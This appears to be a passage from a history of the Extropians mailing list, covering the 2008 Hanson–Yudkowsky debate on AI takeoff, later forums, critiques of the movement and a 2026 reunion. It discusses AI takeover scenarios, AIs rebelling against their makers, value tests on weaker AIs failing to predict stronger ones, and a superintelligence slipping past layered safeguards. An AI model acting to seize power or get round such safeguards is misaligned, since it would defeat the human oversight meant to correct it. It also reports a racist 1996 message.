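Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He then said that Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without overtaking anyone. Hanson concluded that building tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

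Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not made his engineers much faster at building the next tools. He compared them to bonds that pay so little interest that the owner can hardly buy more bonds. This is a good reply because it explains Engelbart's failure and identifies what would have to be different about an AI, though it doesn't show that an AI would differ in that way.

His mathematics had improved as well. He imagined a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that a graph of its position is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve. He then tried other rules, including dy/dt = y², which has the same form as recursive Moore's Law. With dy/dt = log y and a large enough starting value, growth is only a little faster than linear. He wrote that feedback "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick", the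 point Hanson had made in November 1996.

The two men also worked together on a list of factors that would put one competitor far ahead of the rest. Hanson wrote the first version, Yudkowsky accepted every factor and suggested more, and Hanson added many of these. On 18 November Hanson set out seven points of agreement. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Yudkowsky had planned to write an AI by hand in the 1990s, but developers no longer build leading systems that way.

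Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about method as much as ever. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had tested on many cases, and complained that earlier descriptions of a sudden takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy". Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was as new as the first living thing had been, so it could not be predicted from past growth rates. He admitted that he had never thought to check his theory against those rates. He now made only "loose, qualitative" forecasts, which were easier to defend than his old four-year figure but harder to test.

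Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that people could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. His dismissal looks much too confident now that models have succeeded by learning from enormous quantities of text, although that text is also part of the "vast human content heritage" that he said an AI would have to inherit. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they learned, because each would in effect think in its own language, but today's models can trade much of it in English.

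Yudkowsky's view of values changed the most. In 1996 he was certain that superhuman minds would be ethical. When Hanson asked him in 2008 whether he worried more about an unequal race between projects or about AIs rebelling against their makers, he chose rebellion "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He explained that an AI might rewrite itself a billion times and would have to keep exactly the right goals throughout, and he admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI. Hanson thought developers who took the danger seriously could test an AI's values and slow its development, but Yudkowsky did not believe that tests on a weaker AI would show how a stronger one would behave. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

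### What the later forums left out

None of the later forums seems to have adopted the Extropians' complaint procedure. LessWrong's members vote one another's posts up or down, and moderators deal with the rest. The voting probably came from Reddit, whose software LessWrong's founders used to build the site, rather than from the list. The Extropians had tried ratings in the early 1990s, though, and in September 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that off-topic posts would need policing until "collaborative filtering" replaced it.

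Libertarian politics lasted longer among transhumanists than in the rules of their forums. In 1999 Yudkowsky ended his emails with "Voting for Libertarians", but in 2007 he advised readers of Overcoming Bias to keep current politics out of their examples, because politics makes people reason badly. *superlative summary* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, listed among its complaints that the Extropians had left the movement with a legacy of libertarian dogmatism. A reply in brackets agreed that such ideologues were still common. Many people who joined LessWrong held a political creed, although the forum did not require one.

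### A rare workshop or an inherited ideology

Admirers remember the list as a place where people with very different training tested one another's ideas. *The Future Is Extropian* summarises McFadzean's name for this, "generative disagreement", which combined good faith with direct criticism and gave authority to clear thinking instead of credentials. The long arguments about uploads and superintelligence support this. For years, Hanson and Bostrom gave detailed answers to a teenager without a degree, and Vinge conceded points to people he could have ignored. But members also insulted Goertzel when he raised compassion, and the list put off some women before they had posted. McFadzean, who ran the list, understandably described it at its best.

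Another question in the summary is why these norms did not last in the communities that followed. The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson suggests that they did last, at least between those two. But credentials mattered even there. Yudkowsky complained that people used his lack of a doctorate as an excuse to reject ideas they had already found too strange, and Hanson told him that avoiding standard credentials was about the worst way to convince a wide audience.

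Critics argue that the list passed on an ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres place extropianism in a family of seven movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build general AI. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that dreams of immortality, space empires and superintelligence give technology billionaires an excuse for their power. An interviewee in The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* traces modern techno-futurism to extropian ideas and stresses their hostility to the state, "particularly to paying taxes".

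The messages support the critics' claim of continuity. The same people and ideas appear in forum after forum, and Yudkowsky, over his career, both wanted to build a superintelligence and feared one. The critics' case on race is supported by a very damaging message from 1996. In it, Bostrom told the list that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur while discussing how blunt statements offend. He wrote that he liked repugnant formulations if they were logically correct. He apologised publicly in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. The message, sent three years before the argument over Crocker's rules, also shows what could go wrong when members treated offensiveness as a sign of honesty.

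But one man's message doesn't show that the list had a eugenic programme, and More's principles rejected the government coercion that earlier eugenicists had relied on. Members also disagreed in ways that fit poorly with a single inherited ideology. More wanted people to merge with machines, den Otter wanted to stop AI research until he could upload, and Yudkowsky changed sides. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) gives a more mixed account. It attributes Bitcoin and the debate about AI risk to the list's heirs, but also cult-like groups and neoreactionary thought, which rejects democracy.

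### The reunion of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky were still disagreeing when they met online on 9 January 2026. A writer firmly in favour of building AI described the meeting in Mindplex and compared it to a revival festival.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can see how today's models work inside, so nobody can make a superintelligence safe if it is built the same way. Others replied that today's models might only be tools for building something easier to inspect. They also preferred combining several imperfect safeguards to waiting for a perfect one. This works if the safeguards fail for different reasons, but a superintelligence might find a way through all of them at once.

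Some of the proposals were almost thirty years old. One was a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software, much like the shields against grey goo that Sandberg had argued for in 1997. Another was to improve human brains so that people could keep up with AI, which More had preferred and den Otter had hoped for. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work.

Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. In 1999 he had opposed banning nanotechnology research because a ban might leave the technology to Iraq. A treaty enforced by bombing would address that objection, but only if the two countries found the data centres in time and were willing to risk a war over them.
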